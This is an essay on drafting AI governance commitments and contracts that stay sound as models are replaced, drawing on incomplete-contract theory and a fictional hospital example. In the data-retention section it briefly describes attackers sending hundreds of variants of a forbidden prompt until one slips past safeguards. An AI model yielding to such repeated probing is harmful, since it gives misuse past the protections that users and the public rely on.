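# Writing AI governance commitments that hold as models change

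## Why promises about AI models go out of date

An AI governance commitment is a promise about how an organisation will test, secure, supply or restrict an AI model. Developers make these promises in published safety policies, in agreements with cloud companies and governments, and in contracts with customers. Many of the promises run for years, but developers replace their models every few months, so a promise that suited one version may fit the next badly or not at all. For decades, economists and lawyers have studied the related problem of how two parties can write a long-term contract when neither can foresee what will happen during it.

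A 2026 dispute over stored data is one example. Some business customers of the AI developer Anthropic had negotiated "zero data retention", meaning the company would not keep their prompts or the model's outputs. In June Anthropic introduced a more capable class of models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, and the term did not apply to them. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, from 9 June the company kept prompts and outputs from these models for 30 days on every platform that offered them. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks can be detected only by looking across many requests. An attacker may send hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt until one works, and checking each request separately would miss the pattern.

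Anthropic told customers with zero retention that they could go on using older models "under their existing settings and agreements". The consultancy Forrester was blunter in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, which says that using one of the new models voided a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. Which description fits a customer depends on whether its contract applied zero retention to the whole service or to the models on sale when it signed.

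The terms kept changing. Anthropic withdrew the new models on 12 June, citing the US government, and restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to Lutkus (2026) in *If You Work in Law, Healthcare, or Finance, Read This*. On 1 September it changed course on retention. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system that stores the data in cloud infrastructure the customer controls, and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, until the system was ready. CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* attributed the reversal to pushback from large customers, and noted that a month earlier OpenAI had announced its own way of monitoring for misuse without keeping prompts. By 23 November enterprise customers could keep prompts and responses on their own servers, according to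 Bonifacic (2026) in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. In under six months, a customer that wanted the newest model faced three sets of retention rules and an interruption of nearly three weeks, even if its negotiated agreement had not changed.

### Three kinds of document

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, counted 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. A typical promise has an if-then form: if tests show that a model could meaningfully help novices make biological or chemical weapons, then the developer will add stronger security and real-time monitoring. The developer makes this promise to the public, so anyone may complain if the developer breaks it, but they have no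 contract to sue on. Bengio and colleagues also found no standardised external audits of compliance, and they cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Some laws have begun to address these gaps, such as California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for these frameworks.

In a deployment agreement, a developer supplies models to a cloud company, a government or another large partner. Each side makes promises to the other and can enforce them in court or arbitration. Organisations further down the chain usually cannot do this, although the terms affect them. For example, the June retention rule applied to customers who used Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft as well as to those who bought from Anthropic directly. A Microsoft customer with zero retention had to open a separate subscription to use the new models.

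Customer contracts are binding agreements between the vendor of a model and the business or public body that uses it. The customer can complain to the vendor and, if that fails, go to a court or an arbitrator. People whose data passes through the model, such as a hospital's patients, are generally not parties to the contract and have to rely on the customer or on general law.

Contract theory assumes two parties who can hold each other to the terms or agree to change them, so it suits deployment agreements and customer contracts much better than safety frameworks. A safety framework usually has no counterparty and its developer can rewrite it alone, so the theory's account of bargaining mostly doesn't apply. When Bengio and colleagues tabulated the frameworks, Google DeepMind's had reached version 3.0 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) version 2.2. The theory still helps explain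 why a framework has gaps and why outsiders struggle to check it.

### What changes while the wording stays the same

The running example is a fictional hospital group. It signs a four-year contract for a model that drafts discharge summaries, the letters that tell a patient's regular doctor what happened in hospital and what should happen next. A physician checks and signs every draft. Before signing the contract, the group tested the vendor's current model on its own past cases and liked the results. Afterwards, it connected the model to its records system and trained its staff. The vendor replaces the model about every four months, so the group will use about twelve models over the contract, and it has tested only one of them.

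Replacement is the most obvious change under an unchanged promise, but there are others:

- A new model takes over. It may write better summaries on average and still fail where its predecessor did not, for instance by leaving out a medicine that the hospital stopped. Improvement can upset terms too: in the retention dispute, it was the new models' greater ability that led Anthropic to withdraw zero retention.
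- The vendor swaps the model behind an unchanged name. Developers offer pinned identifiers, each of which stands for one fixed version, and also aliases, names that point to whichever version the developer currently assigns to them. Digital Matters' *How to Pin AI Model Versions So Your CMS Plugins Keep Working* (2026) explains the difference to website owners, whose plugins may behave differently once an alias moves. A hospital whose software calls an alias can receive a different model overnight without having touched anything.
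- Safeguards or refusal rules change around the same model. Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share one underlying model, and Fable 5 adds safeguards, particularly in cybersecurity and biology. If the hospital's vendor tightened its filter on drug information, the model might start refusing to summarise admissions for overdose.
- The model gets new tools. Drafting a letter carries one set of risks, and permission to search the records system or send the letter carries another. More broadly, Bengio and colleagues report that gains in ability come increasingly from techniques that developers apply after initial training, including more computing power at the moment of use. A duty to test a model once, when training ends, would miss those gains.
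- Staff at the developer use a model before its release. Whether a promise reaches that period depends on the verb. Under Meta's framework, in Bengio and colleagues' summary, a "high" risk rating means that the company does not release the model, and only a "critical" rating means that it stops development. A promise not to release leaves employees free to use the model in the meantime, unless some other rule forbids it.

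The last of these may matter more than all the rest to a reader of a safety framework, but rarely to the hospital, which never sees an unreleased model.

### Why the parties leave gaps

An incomplete contract does not say what each side must do in every situation that may arise. Oliver Hart shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for work on such contracts. His prize lecture, *Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017), contrasts them with the complete contracts of earlier theory, in which the parties write down everything that can ever happen. Real contracts, he observed, are "poorly worded, ambiguous, and leave out important things". In *Oliver S. Hart*, a profile by the Swiss bank UBS, he discusses agreements meant to last 30 or even 50 years, whose terms may stop being appropriate along the way. The hospital group can expect the same problem after four months.

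*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) collects the standard reasons for gaps in contracts and applies them to AI systems, treating the reward function that a designer gives a system as an incomplete contract. How people and organisations should write promises to one another is a different question.

Some gaps come from events nobody thought of. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. It looks complete, but the parties presumably did not mean to require delivery after a hurricane wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas. Similarly, "The model will draft discharge summaries" leaves open what happens if the vendor withdraws the model for three weeks, or if a new version drafts good summaries only when the vendor is allowed to store them.

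Other gaps remain because filling them costs too much. Thompson (2024), in *AI and the law*, gives the example of a man buying a used van. His lawyer deals first with the most likely and serious problems, so each further clause is worth less than the one before. Each also costs more, because the remaining contingencies are harder to foresee and describe. The buyer stops when another clause would cost as much as it would save in later disputes, and the contract leaves out the remaining contingencies. Generative AI makes drafting cheaper, which is a reason to write more clauses. It also makes litigation cheaper, which reduces the value of settling matters in advance and is a reason to write fewer. Thompson leaves the net effect open.

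Cheaper drafting does not help with facts that no outsider can check. A fact is verifiable if a party can prove it to an outsider, such as a court or an arbitrator, deciding whether the other side kept its word. Both parties may plainly see a fact that neither can prove to an outsider. Suppose the hospital's physicians notice that the ninth model buries changes of medication in the middle of a paragraph, and the vendor's engineers privately agree. A judge would see two fluent letters and hear two experts disagree about them. A clause promising "summaries of equal quality" would therefore give the hospital little protection. The rate of wrong doses in a fixed sample of 500 cases is verifiable, but it measures only part of what the hospital wants from a summary.

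In late 2026, an AI agent could rerun the hospital's test cases on every new version at little cost, though this helps only with questions that a test can answer. Thompson therefore seems too pessimistic in expecting that generative AI, because it produces text, would do little to reduce the cost of verifying or enforcing terms.

Parties also leave gaps on purpose. They may expect better information later and plan to settle the point then. Or one party may keep quiet about something it knows. For example, a vendor that already plans to drop a feature has a reason not to propose a clause about dropped features.

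### Renegotiation, hold-up and trust

When something happens that the contract doesn't cover, the parties can renegotiate. Hart's standard example is a power plant built next to a coal mine, whose owner signs a long-term contract for the mine's coal. Ten years later, the coal's ash content turns out to matter. High-ash coal is cheaper to mine but more expensive to burn, and the contract doesn't forbid it. The plant's owner can ask for cleaner coal, but the mine's owner can charge a high price for it because hauling coal from elsewhere would be very expensive. Economists call it hold-up when one party has invested in a relationship and the other uses the resulting dependence to extract better terms.

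The hospital group is in the power plant's position. Switching vendors would be slow and expensive once it has connected its records system and trained its staff. If the fifth model no longer produces the medication table the group's physicians rely on, and the contract does not mention the table, the vendor can offer to restore it for a fee.

Economists have identified different losses from such episodes. Oliver Williamson mostly studied the waste in bargaining. In the hospital's case, that would be the six weeks in which the two sides argue over the fee while physicians type the tables by hand. Sanford Grossman and Hart, in a 1986 model, assumed that the bargaining goes smoothly and found the loss in decisions made before it starts. A power plant that expects hold-up may build at an equal distance from several mines and pay more for transport from then on. A hospital that expects hold-up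 may have staff copy text by hand instead of connecting the model to its records, so that it can leave at any time.

On Grossman and Hart's account, the mine has power over the plant because an asset's owner holds the residual control right, which is the right to decide whatever the contract leaves open. The plant could protect itself by buying the mine, but this would weaken the mine manager's incentive to find improvements. A hospital group cannot buy an AI developer. It can come closest to ownership by running a downloadable model on its own machines, where nobody else decides when the model changes. Otherwise, the vendor decides everything the contract does not, including when to next replace the model.

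Most business relationships survive gaps in their contracts without a crisis, and often without anyone consulting the contract. A relational contract is an agreement that both sides keep because they value the continuing relationship, whether or not a court would enforce it. The legal scholar Ian Macneil argued that all exchange depends partly on things outside the bargain, such as custom, kinship and law. In an example from Macneil (1979), in *Essays on the Nature of Contract*, a hunter trades 15 pounds of meat for 30 pounds of a farmer's potatoes. Both are better off, but only because they live in a society where trading is easier than robbery.

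The best-known evidence comes from Wisconsin, where Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers, mostly about manufacturing. In law, a buyer who cancels an order owes the seller its expenses and its lost profit. All ten purchasing agents asked about this expected to cancel freely and pay only the seller's major expenses, and all 17 sales staff said that they often had to accept this. When problems arose, people telephoned each other, because, as one purchasing agent explained, "You don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you hope to do business again. A packaging manufacturer audited samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that 60 to 75 per cent, depending on the year, had no agreed terms or no binding contract. Klein (2013), in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*, quotes a later passage in which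 Williamson took such findings as support for the view that parties settle disputes "more often" by private arrangement than in court.

Macaulay called his findings preliminary and warned that sampling bias could be considerable. His explanation for them also limits how far they apply to AI. Manufacturers could do without detailed terms because a buyer could test most goods against a specification, because trade customs filled the gaps, and because a salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for five to 25 years. Buyers also split orders between suppliers so one default would not stop the assembly line. The hospital group has one vendor, a product whose quality is partly a matter of judgement, and no settled custom about what counts as "the same model". It is more like the makers of special industrial machines in Macaulay's sample, who negotiated contracts carefully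 because a single machine took up so much of their capital.

Even so, the retention dispute of 2026 ended much as Macaulay would have predicted. Anthropic developed the replacement system with its three large cloud partners and more than 100 customers, in industries including healthcare and financial services. A single hospital group with the same complaint against a smaller vendor would have had far less bargaining power, and more reason to have put the point in writing.

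## Choosing between fixed and flexible terms

Once the hospital group decides to put a point in writing, it has to decide how tightly to fix it. For example, the contract can require the vendor to give 60 days' notice before replacing the model, which is a precise rule. It can require "reasonable notice", a broad standard that somebody will have to interpret later. Or it can let the vendor choose any notice period from 30 to 90 days, which is a permitted range.

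A rule takes the most work when the parties write it. They have to decide how long the physicians need to test a new version, and whether an urgent security fix should wait that long. The rule is then easy to apply, because anyone can check the dates to see whether the vendor complied. A standard is quick to write, but the parties have to work out what was reasonable whenever they disagree. The hospital expects about eleven replacements in four years, so thinking hard about notice once will probably take less work than arguing about it repeatedly. For an event that may never happen, such as a takeover of the vendor, a standard is often the better choice, since nobody has to settle the details unless it happens.

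Rules and standards also fail in different ways. A rule requiring 60 days' notice would unreasonably delay a patch that stops the model from inventing allergies. A standard of "reasonable notice" would accommodate the patch, but neither side can be sure beforehand how a judge would interpret it in other cases. A range is almost as easy to enforce as a rule, because any choice inside it complies. But it can strain the relationship, since a vendor that always gives 30 days complies and still annoys the hospital, a kind of annoyance central to Oliver Hart and John Moore's theory of contracts.

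### How a contract shapes expectations

Hart and Moore (2008), in *Contracts as Reference Points*, start with two parties who choose each other in a competitive market and then become hard to replace. In one of their examples, a bride's father can approach many caterers six months before the wedding, but a week before, he and the caterer he hired depend on each other. A court can enforce only part of what they owe each other, because a judge can tell whether the caterer served food but not whether the cake was good. Hart and Moore assume that doing the job well costs a party about the same as doing the enforceable minimum, so people do it well as long as they feel fairly treated.

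Their central assumption is that each side feels entitled to the best outcome the contract permits. A party that gets less feels aggrieved and responds by shading, keeping to the letter of the agreement but not its spirit. The caterer skimps on ingredients or refuses a last-minute change, and the father quibbles over details and pays late. In the hospital's case, the vendor's engineers might answer every support request on the last permitted day, and the physicians might stop sending back the corrected drafts that help the vendor improve its product.

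A party's grievance, in the model, is the gap between the best payoff the contract allowed it and the payoff it got. For each unit of grievance, the party imposes a loss of θ (theta) on the other side, where θ is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. So:

total loss from shading = θ × (buyer's grievance + seller's grievance)

Suppose a product is worth 100 to the buyer and costs the seller nothing, and the two have not agreed on a price in advance. The buyer hopes to pay 0 and the seller hopes to get 100. At a price of 30, the buyer's grievance is 30 and the seller's is 70. At 50, each has a grievance of 50. The sum is 100 at every price, so the loss is always 100θ. Offering the seller more money to cooperate doesn't help, because the buyer's grievance rises by as much as the seller's falls. Fixing the price early, while both still have alternatives, removes the loss because neither then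 has a better permitted outcome to hope for.

A wider range therefore leaves more room for disappointment. So does a vague standard, which works much like a range with unwritten limits. But a fixed price may rule out a deal that would have benefited both sides.

### The price of flexibility in three states

Suppose the hospital may want the vendor to cover a new clinic next year. Nobody yet knows what this will be worth to the hospital or cost the vendor, but there are three possibilities:

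| State | Value to the hospital | Cost to the vendor | Gain from the deal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| B | 120 | 80 | 40 |
| C | 120 | 20 | 100 |

Both sides will see which state has arrived, but neither can prove it to an outsider, and either can decline the extra work. Suppose θ is one half. This example is adapted from one by Hart and Moore.

At a fixed price of 60, the deal goes ahead in A and C, but the vendor refuses in B because the work would cost it 80.

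Now suppose the contract allows any price from 60 to 80 and the hospital chooses. In A the hospital pays 60, and the vendor has no complaint because it knows the hospital would reject any higher price. In B the hospital pays 80, the least the vendor will accept, and again neither side has a complaint. In C both sides would accept any price in the range, but the hospital feels entitled to pay 60 and the vendor feels entitled to receive 80. Whatever price the hospital picks, their grievances add up to 20 and shading destroys 10, so the deal yields 90 instead of 100.

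If the probabilities of A, B and C are 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the expected gains are:

- fixed price: 0.2 × 40 + 0.7 × 100 = 78
- range: 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 40 + 0.7 × 90 = 75

If B becomes more likely, so that the probabilities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, the fixed price yields 68 and the range yields 70. The range saves 40 in state B and costs 10 in state C, so it is better only when B is more than a quarter as likely as C. With A at 0.2, B's probability must be above 16 per cent. Flexibility is therefore worth having only if the unusual states in which it helps are likely enough, and how likely they must be depends on the stakes. If the deal in B were worth 400 instead of 40, a 2 per cent chance would be enough.

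A contract that a court could apply state by state would do better than either a fixed price or a range. It would set the price at 80 in B and 60 otherwise, leave nothing to argue about, and yield 82 in the first case and 76 in the second. Before settling for a range, a drafter should look for a provable sign that B has occurred, such as an invoice for the vendor's computing costs.

The example also assumes that nobody reopens a fixed price. Suppose that in B the parties renegotiate, argue over the whole gain of 40 and lose half of it to shading. The fixed price then yields 80 in the first case and 72 in the second, beating the range both times. Hart and Moore think this is too optimistic. If the vendor knows that the price can rise to 80 in B, it may not accept 60 in C, so the fixed price in effect becomes a range.

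### What to fix and who should choose

Price mainly divides the gain between the parties, while the choice of task affects how large the gain is. Hart and Moore give the example of a host who hires a musician before knowing whether the evening will call for Bach or Shostakovich. Under most conditions they consider, the host and musician should fix the fee in advance. The programme should be left open only if one of the two cares about it much more than the other, and that person should choose it.

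If the host chooses the composer, the musician resents playing the harder piece, and this resentment causes a loss of θδ, where δ is the extra burden on the musician. If the contract names the composer, it names the wrong one half the time, so the average loss is half of Δ − δ, where Δ is what the right music is worth to the host. The host should therefore choose when Δ is greater than (1 + 2θ)δ. If θ is one half, the right music must be worth more to the host than twice the musician's extra burden. In the hospital's contract, the layout of the medication table easily passes this test, because physicians care a great deal about it and the vendor can change it cheaply. The vendor should choose which data centre runs the model, provided the data stay where the law requires.

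However, a fixed price can become outdated. People compare their contract with what others are paying, and Hart and Moore suggest that this is why someone might sign a caterer for a wedding in six months but wait if the wedding is five years off. A hospital that fixes a price per summary for four years may find in year three that new customers pay a third as much. It will resent the price even though it agreed to it. Hart (2009), in *Hold-up, Asset Ownership, and Reference Points*, argues that a fixed price works well in normal times, but that when value or cost is unusually high or low, one side will abandon the contract and hold up the other. Indexing the price can reduce this temptation. The hospital could tie its price to the vendor's public price list and pay, say, 10 per cent less than new customers.

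Adding a clause for every foreseeable event does not always improve a contract. Halonen-Akatwijuka and Hart (2013), in *More is Less*, use reference points to explain why parties often leave out events they could easily foresee and describe. For instance, if a contract grants a 20 per cent discount when a new version arrives late, the hospital may come to expect the same discount for every other disappointment.

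### Evidence from the laboratory

When Hart and Moore published the theory, they acknowledged that no experiment supported their exact assumptions. *Contracts as Reference Points—Experimental Evidence* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2011) reports an experiment with 328 students in Zurich. Each student played either a buyer or a seller for 15 rounds. The groups of two buyers and two sellers changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

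In each round, a buyer chose either a rigid contract, with one price, or a flexible one, with a price range. Two sellers then competed for the contract in an auction, which set the rigid price or the bottom of the range. The top of the range was 140. Next, the computer drew the seller's cost, which was 20 with 80 per cent probability and 80 otherwise. Under a flexible contract, the buyer then picked a price from the range. The price in a rigid contract was too low to cover the high cost, so there was no trade when the cost was 80.

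Finally, the seller chose the quality. Normal quality was worth 140 to the buyer and low quality 100. Low quality also cost the seller 5 more to produce, so a seller who cared only about money would never choose it, and a buyer who expected this would always take the flexible contract. In fact buyers chose the rigid contract half the time, and sellers shaded much more often under the flexible one:

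| | Rigid contract | Flexible contract |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average price when cost was low | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Shading when cost was low | 6% | 25% |
| Shading when cost was high | no trade | 30% |
| Buyer's average profit | 77.9 | 68.9 |
| Seller's average profit | 18.1 | 27.2 |

Sellers with flexible contracts earned more but still punished buyers more often. Hart and Moore predicted this, and it is hard to explain if people object only to unequal shares. Buyers' higher profits under rigid contracts are weaker evidence for rigidity than they look. Buyer and seller together earned about 96 under either contract, so rigidity mostly moved money from sellers to buyers. Fehr and colleagues also note that different parameters, such as a higher chance of the high cost, could easily have made the flexible contract more profitable for buyers.

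When the experimenters narrowed the range by lowering its top from 140 to 95, just high enough to permit trade at the high cost, shading fell from 30 to 5 per cent in the high-cost state and from 25 to 19 per cent in the low-cost state.

A later paper, *How Do Informal Agreements and Revision Shape Contractual Reference Points?* (Fehr, Hart and Zehnder, 2015), tested two other remedies, using data from 692 participants, including those in the original sessions. In one version, buyers with flexible contracts could make a non-binding announcement of what they planned to pay at each cost. Shading in the low-cost state fell from 23 to 12 per cent, still well above the 4 per cent under rigid contracts. Buyers who announced a high price and then paid a low one provoked more shading, so a vendor should describe how it expects to use its discretion only if it means to act that way.

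The other version let buyers replace the contract after learning the cost. They raised the price in 80 per cent of the rigid contracts that would otherwise have prevented trade, and sellers then shaded about as often as under a flexible contract. When the cost was low and the buyer kept to the agreed price, shading stayed at 6 per cent. Sellers knew that the buyer could pay more but did not expect it, contrary to Hart and Moore's worry about reopening a fixed price. Buyers earned 85.4 with rigid contracts and 80.8 with flexible ones. In this setting, fixing the price and revising it when both sides stood to gain worked better than writing in flexibility from the start.

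All of this evidence comes from experiments in which students traded an imaginary product for two hours. Field studies of technology contracts are a better guide to how much detail firms find worth writing, while the experiments are more useful for showing when a fixed term stops preventing conflict.

### When one side dictates the terms

Hart and Moore assume that competition sets the original terms. A seller accepts a low price because no other buyer offers more. Fehr, Hart and Zehnder tested this in *Contracts, Reference Points, and Competition* (2009) by removing the auction and running the experiment with 136 new participants. A computer drew prices at random from those that the earlier auctions had produced, so only the origin of the prices differed. Under rigid contracts, shading rose from 6 to 33 per cent. Buyers now earned 68.8 with rigid contracts and 71.2 with flexible ones, a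 difference that was not statistically significant, and they chose the rigid contract only 18 per cent of the time.

In that experiment the buyer saw the price before choosing the contract type. The 2011 paper repeated the test with buyers who had to choose before seeing the price, and shading under rigid contracts rose only to 16 per cent. Sellers apparently blamed buyers more when the buyers had seen the low price before locking it in.

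One side sets the terms of many AI agreements and commitments. A small clinic, for example, accepts the vendor's standard contract, and a developer writes its safety framework alone. No participant in these experiments dictated a price, so the experiments do not measure how people react to imposed terms. But if sellers resented a buyer for locking in a price drawn by a computer, they would probably feel at least as much resentment toward a buyer who had set the price. A rigid term may therefore not settle the other side's expectations when one party imposes it.

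Standard terms can be shaped by competition rather than dictated, as when five vendors bid for the hospital's business and it picks one without editing a clause. The hospital should therefore collect rival offers and settle the important terms before it connects its records system, because competition won't have shaped any terms the vendor adds afterwards. In the 2015 experiment, when buyers used their power of revision to push the price below the agreed level, sellers shaded more than half the time, which suggests how badly later changes can go.

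Fixing the terms of a safety framework limits the developer's discretion and gives outsiders something to check. Unlike a contract, the framework has no counterparty who might feel shortchanged if the terms were left open. The developer can still do less than a commitment intends while keeping to its letter. For example, a company that has promised to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon can run the test with little effort to draw out what the model can do. People disagree about how binding these frameworks should be, and the theory of contracts as reference points does not settle the matter.

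### Can a clever procedure replace missing terms?

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole raised a more basic objection to theories of incomplete contracts in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). They argue that the parties need not describe future events if they can estimate the probabilities of their possible payoffs. The hospital and vendor cannot describe the ninth model today, but they can agree now on how the price will depend on the model's value and cost, and fill in the physical details when it arrives. They then need a procedure that makes each side report value and cost truthfully.

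Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, gives a simplified version in which the price rises with the value that the hospital reports. The service is worth 120 to the hospital, but it reports 60 to get a lower price. If the vendor challenges the report, the hospital must pay the vendor a fine and then choose between no service at no charge and the service at a price of 90. Because it values the service at 120, the hospital takes the service, which reveals that it lied. If it valued the service at only 60, it would choose no service, the challenge would fail, and the vendor would pay a fine twice as large as the one it collected. The vendor therefore challenges only false reports, and the hospital has no reason to make one. A matching procedure gives the vendor a reason to report its cost truthfully.

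The weak point is the vendor's fine. If the hospital received it, the hospital would gain by making a valid challenge fail, so the fine has to go to an outsider. But just before the outsider is paid, the vendor and the hospital would rather cancel that part of the contract and share the money, and if the hospital gets much of it, the incentive to lie returns. Segal (1999), in *Complexity and Renegotiation*, studied a case in which only one of many possible future trades will be worthwhile and nobody can prevent renegotiation. As the number of possible trades grows, elaborate contracts of this kind lose their advantage over waiting and bargaining later. Hart and Moore (1999), in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts*, replied to Maskin and Tirole with a model intended to put incomplete contracts on a rigorous footing.

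Maskin proposes replacing the fine with a coin toss that decides whether the vendor pays the hospital a large sum or receives the same sum from it. On average the hospital gains nothing, so it has no reason to sabotage a valid challenge. A vendor that dislikes risk will still avoid making a false challenge. In theory, this restores the result if both parties are averse to risk.

Reference points create a further problem. In state C of the earlier example, the vendor wants the hospital to follow the procedure as if the state were B, and resents it for refusing. Hart and Moore argued in 2008 that people feel aggrieved about every outcome a procedure could have produced, even those that never occur when everyone plays as intended. On their assumptions, the procedure does no better than the range of 60 to 80.

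Maskin concedes that it may be too much to expect people to forecast their payoffs, and this is the most serious difficulty for AI contracts. The hospital would need to assign probabilities to how much a model due in three years will be worth to it, without knowing what that model will do. Maskin proposed the procedure as a teaching device and did not suggest that firms use it. Still, writing terms around consequences is useful. Even if a drafter cannot describe the ninth model, they can state what the vendor owes if more than 1 per cent of the summaries in a fixed test contain a wrong dose.

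### A short test for each term

A drafter can put these questions to each term of an AI commitment:

1. Does the term only divide money or risk between the parties? If so, fix it, and in a long agreement consider tying it to a published figure.
2. Could an outsider tell which circumstances have arisen? If so, write a rule for each.
3. If not, how likely is a fixed term to fail, and how much would be lost? Leave the term open only if that loss, weighted by its probability, is greater than the likely cost of friction in ordinary times.
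4. If the term stays open, who has most to lose from a bad choice? Let that party choose, within the narrowest range that covers the plausible cases, and have it explain beforehand how it expects to choose.

The hospital would fix its discount from the public price and require 60 days' notice, with a written exception for security patches. It would keep the right to choose the layout of the summaries. A developer drafting a safety framework would fix who must approve a release and when it will publish test results. It would leave the test methods open, because those that suit this year's model may miss what next year's can do. The fourth question is harder to satisfy here, because the developer chooses how to run the tests but the public has most to lose from a careless one. That is a reason to require the developer to publish its methods, or to give an outside evaluator a say in them.

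## What long-term technology contracts show about detail and flexibility

Several researchers have collected the contracts that firms and governments sign when they buy technology, to see when the parties add detail and when they leave terms open. The studies predate today's AI models, but they show how people with money at stake contract for a product that may change.

### Buying an engine before its faults are known

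In *The Efficiency of Incomplete Contracts*, Crocker and Reynolds (1993) examined how the US Air Force priced aircraft engines. They concluded that the parties made each contract about as complete as was worthwhile, given the cost of drafting and the risk of hold-up.

*Relational Contract* (Reynolds, 1989), a doctoral thesis that Crocker supervised, shows how such a test works. Reynolds spent 81 days in an Air Force contracting office and read the 13 contracts under which the Air Force bought one type of engine from two suppliers, along with about 1,500 modifications to them. From these he identified 44 purchases between 1970 and 1987, and he rated how firmly the parties had fixed each price at signing on a scale from 1 to 9.

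At 9 on the scale, the price was final. In the middle, the parties set a ceiling and negotiated the exact price later, and sometimes the engines arrived before they had agreed on it. The loosest prices were targets, with a rule for sharing any overrun. For example, the two sides might set a target cost of $100,000, a profit of $15,000 and a ceiling price of $125,000, with the government bearing 60 per cent of any overrun. If the engine costs $110,000 to make, the supplier's profit falls by $4,000. At a cost of about $116,670, the price reaches its ceiling, and the supplier bears any further cost. A hospital and its vendor could share the cost of retesting each new model in the same way.

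Reynolds compared the firmness of the price with three features of each purchase. His basic statistical method, with an allowance for gradual change over the years, gave these results:

- Price was looser when delivery was further away, by about one step on the scale for every three and a half years.
- It was looser when the engine was less settled, by one step for every 80 or so engineering changes that the Air Force approved between that purchase and the next.
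- It was firmer when the supplier had a record of going to court. Each extra case in the previous five years, including those of its parent and sister companies, went with a price about 0.28 steps firmer.

The contracting officers had told Reynolds to expect the last result. In their experience, a company that had litigated disputes instead of negotiating would do so again, and they read trade publications to track who was suing whom.

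The link with disputes survived every statistical method Reynolds tried, but competition between suppliers could also explain it. The Air Force had only one supplier until it added a second in 1984, and 18 of the 44 purchases date from then or later. Each supplier then feared losing business to the other, so the Air Force could insist on firmer prices. Disputes were rising over the same years. Purchases before 1979 followed at most three cases, while later ones followed at least six. Much of the evidence therefore compares early purchases with late ones. When Reynolds allowed for the passage of time, the estimated effect of disputes fell by almost half.

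The result for technological uncertainty is weaker. With a method meant to correct for the parties' choice of purchase timing, the estimate had the wrong sign in one version and was only marginally significant in another. The uncertainty measure also assumes that officers could foresee how many changes an engine would need.

Reynolds measured only how firmly the contracts fixed the price. The contracts were much clearer about who could change the engine. Federal rules let the Air Force order changes to drawings and specifications without the supplier's consent. The hospital group, by contrast, knows its price, but the vendor decides when the model changes.

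### What partners learn to write

The Air Force studies treat each contract as a sensible response to the circumstances. Other research looks at how people learn what to write. In *Learning to Contract*, Mayer and Argyres (2004) studied 11 contracts that two companies in the personal computer industry signed with each other between 1989 and 1997. Changes in the assets at risk could not fully explain many of the changes in the contracts. For instance, the companies ran into unexpected communication problems and tried different clauses on communication until they found a set that worked.

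A case study of one pair cannot show how common this is. *Complementarity and Evolution of Contractual Provisions* (Argyres, Bercovitz and Mayer, 2007) examines 386 contracts from the files of a single IT services supplier, which it calls Compustar. The contracts date from 1986 to 1998, and most customers were large American companies. A typical contract ran to about five pages and covered one project. Two Compustar engineers rated how fully each contract described the task, on a seven-point scale, and noted whether it planned for any contingencies. They found no contingency planning in 41 per cent of the contracts.

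Some of the contingency clauses were general. In one contract, either side could request a change to the work, price or timetable, which took effect only once both had approved it in writing. Other clauses dealt with specific problems. In a project to move a customer's programs to a different system, the parties expected that some code would need restructuring, so they agreed to choose among the alternatives jointly and to keep a list of what they had changed and why. The hospital could use almost the same clause to record how its templates and instructions change with each new model.

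After allowing for other features of each project, Argyres and colleagues found that the two kinds of clause responded differently to circumstances:

| Circumstance | Planning for contingencies | Description of the task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longer history with the customer | more likely | no clear difference |
| Later in the period | more likely | less detailed |
| Customer's staff did part of the work | more likely | more detailed |
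| Quality hard to check | less likely in one of three estimates | less detailed |
| Project needed more innovation | less likely in one of three estimates | more detailed |

By these estimates, if a contract had a 50 per cent chance of containing a contingency clause, another year of working together would have raised that chance to between 62 and 66 per cent.

Contracts that planned for contingencies also described the task more fully, by about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale. Argyres and colleagues attribute this to learning. People who work out what might go wrong discover what they need to say about the task, and people who spell out each side's duties notice what might prevent those duties from being carried out. Some customers may also just prefer thorough paperwork, so the researchers looked at consecutive contracts with the same customer. If the earlier contract had planned for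 contingencies, the next described its task more fully, by about half a point. But this result only just passed a lenient test of statistical significance, and a customer who always prefers thorough paperwork would produce the same pattern.

The researchers had not expected task descriptions to become less detailed over the years. They suggest that Compustar's growing reputation made buyers less demanding, or that the company learned which details nobody needed. Either way, experience shifted effort from describing the work to planning for changes in it, rather than simply making the contracts longer. That priority seems sensible for a hospital whose vendor replaces the model every four months.

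Task descriptions scored between 0.7 and 1 point lower when a brief, inexpensive check could not establish whether the work was good. Compustar's customers got less detail in these cases, though a buyer might want more to make up for being unable to judge the result. This is presumably because work that is hard to judge is also hard to describe. Discharge summaries are likely to have the same problem.

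### Does trust replace detail?

Sociologists and management scholars have often argued that trust and detailed contracts are substitutes, so partners who trust each other write less down. Macaulay's businessmen, who telephoned each other instead of reading out clauses, fit that view. The managers whom Mayer and Argyres interviewed saw the two as complements, each making the other more useful. They reported that detail had increased trust because each side knew what to expect of the other.

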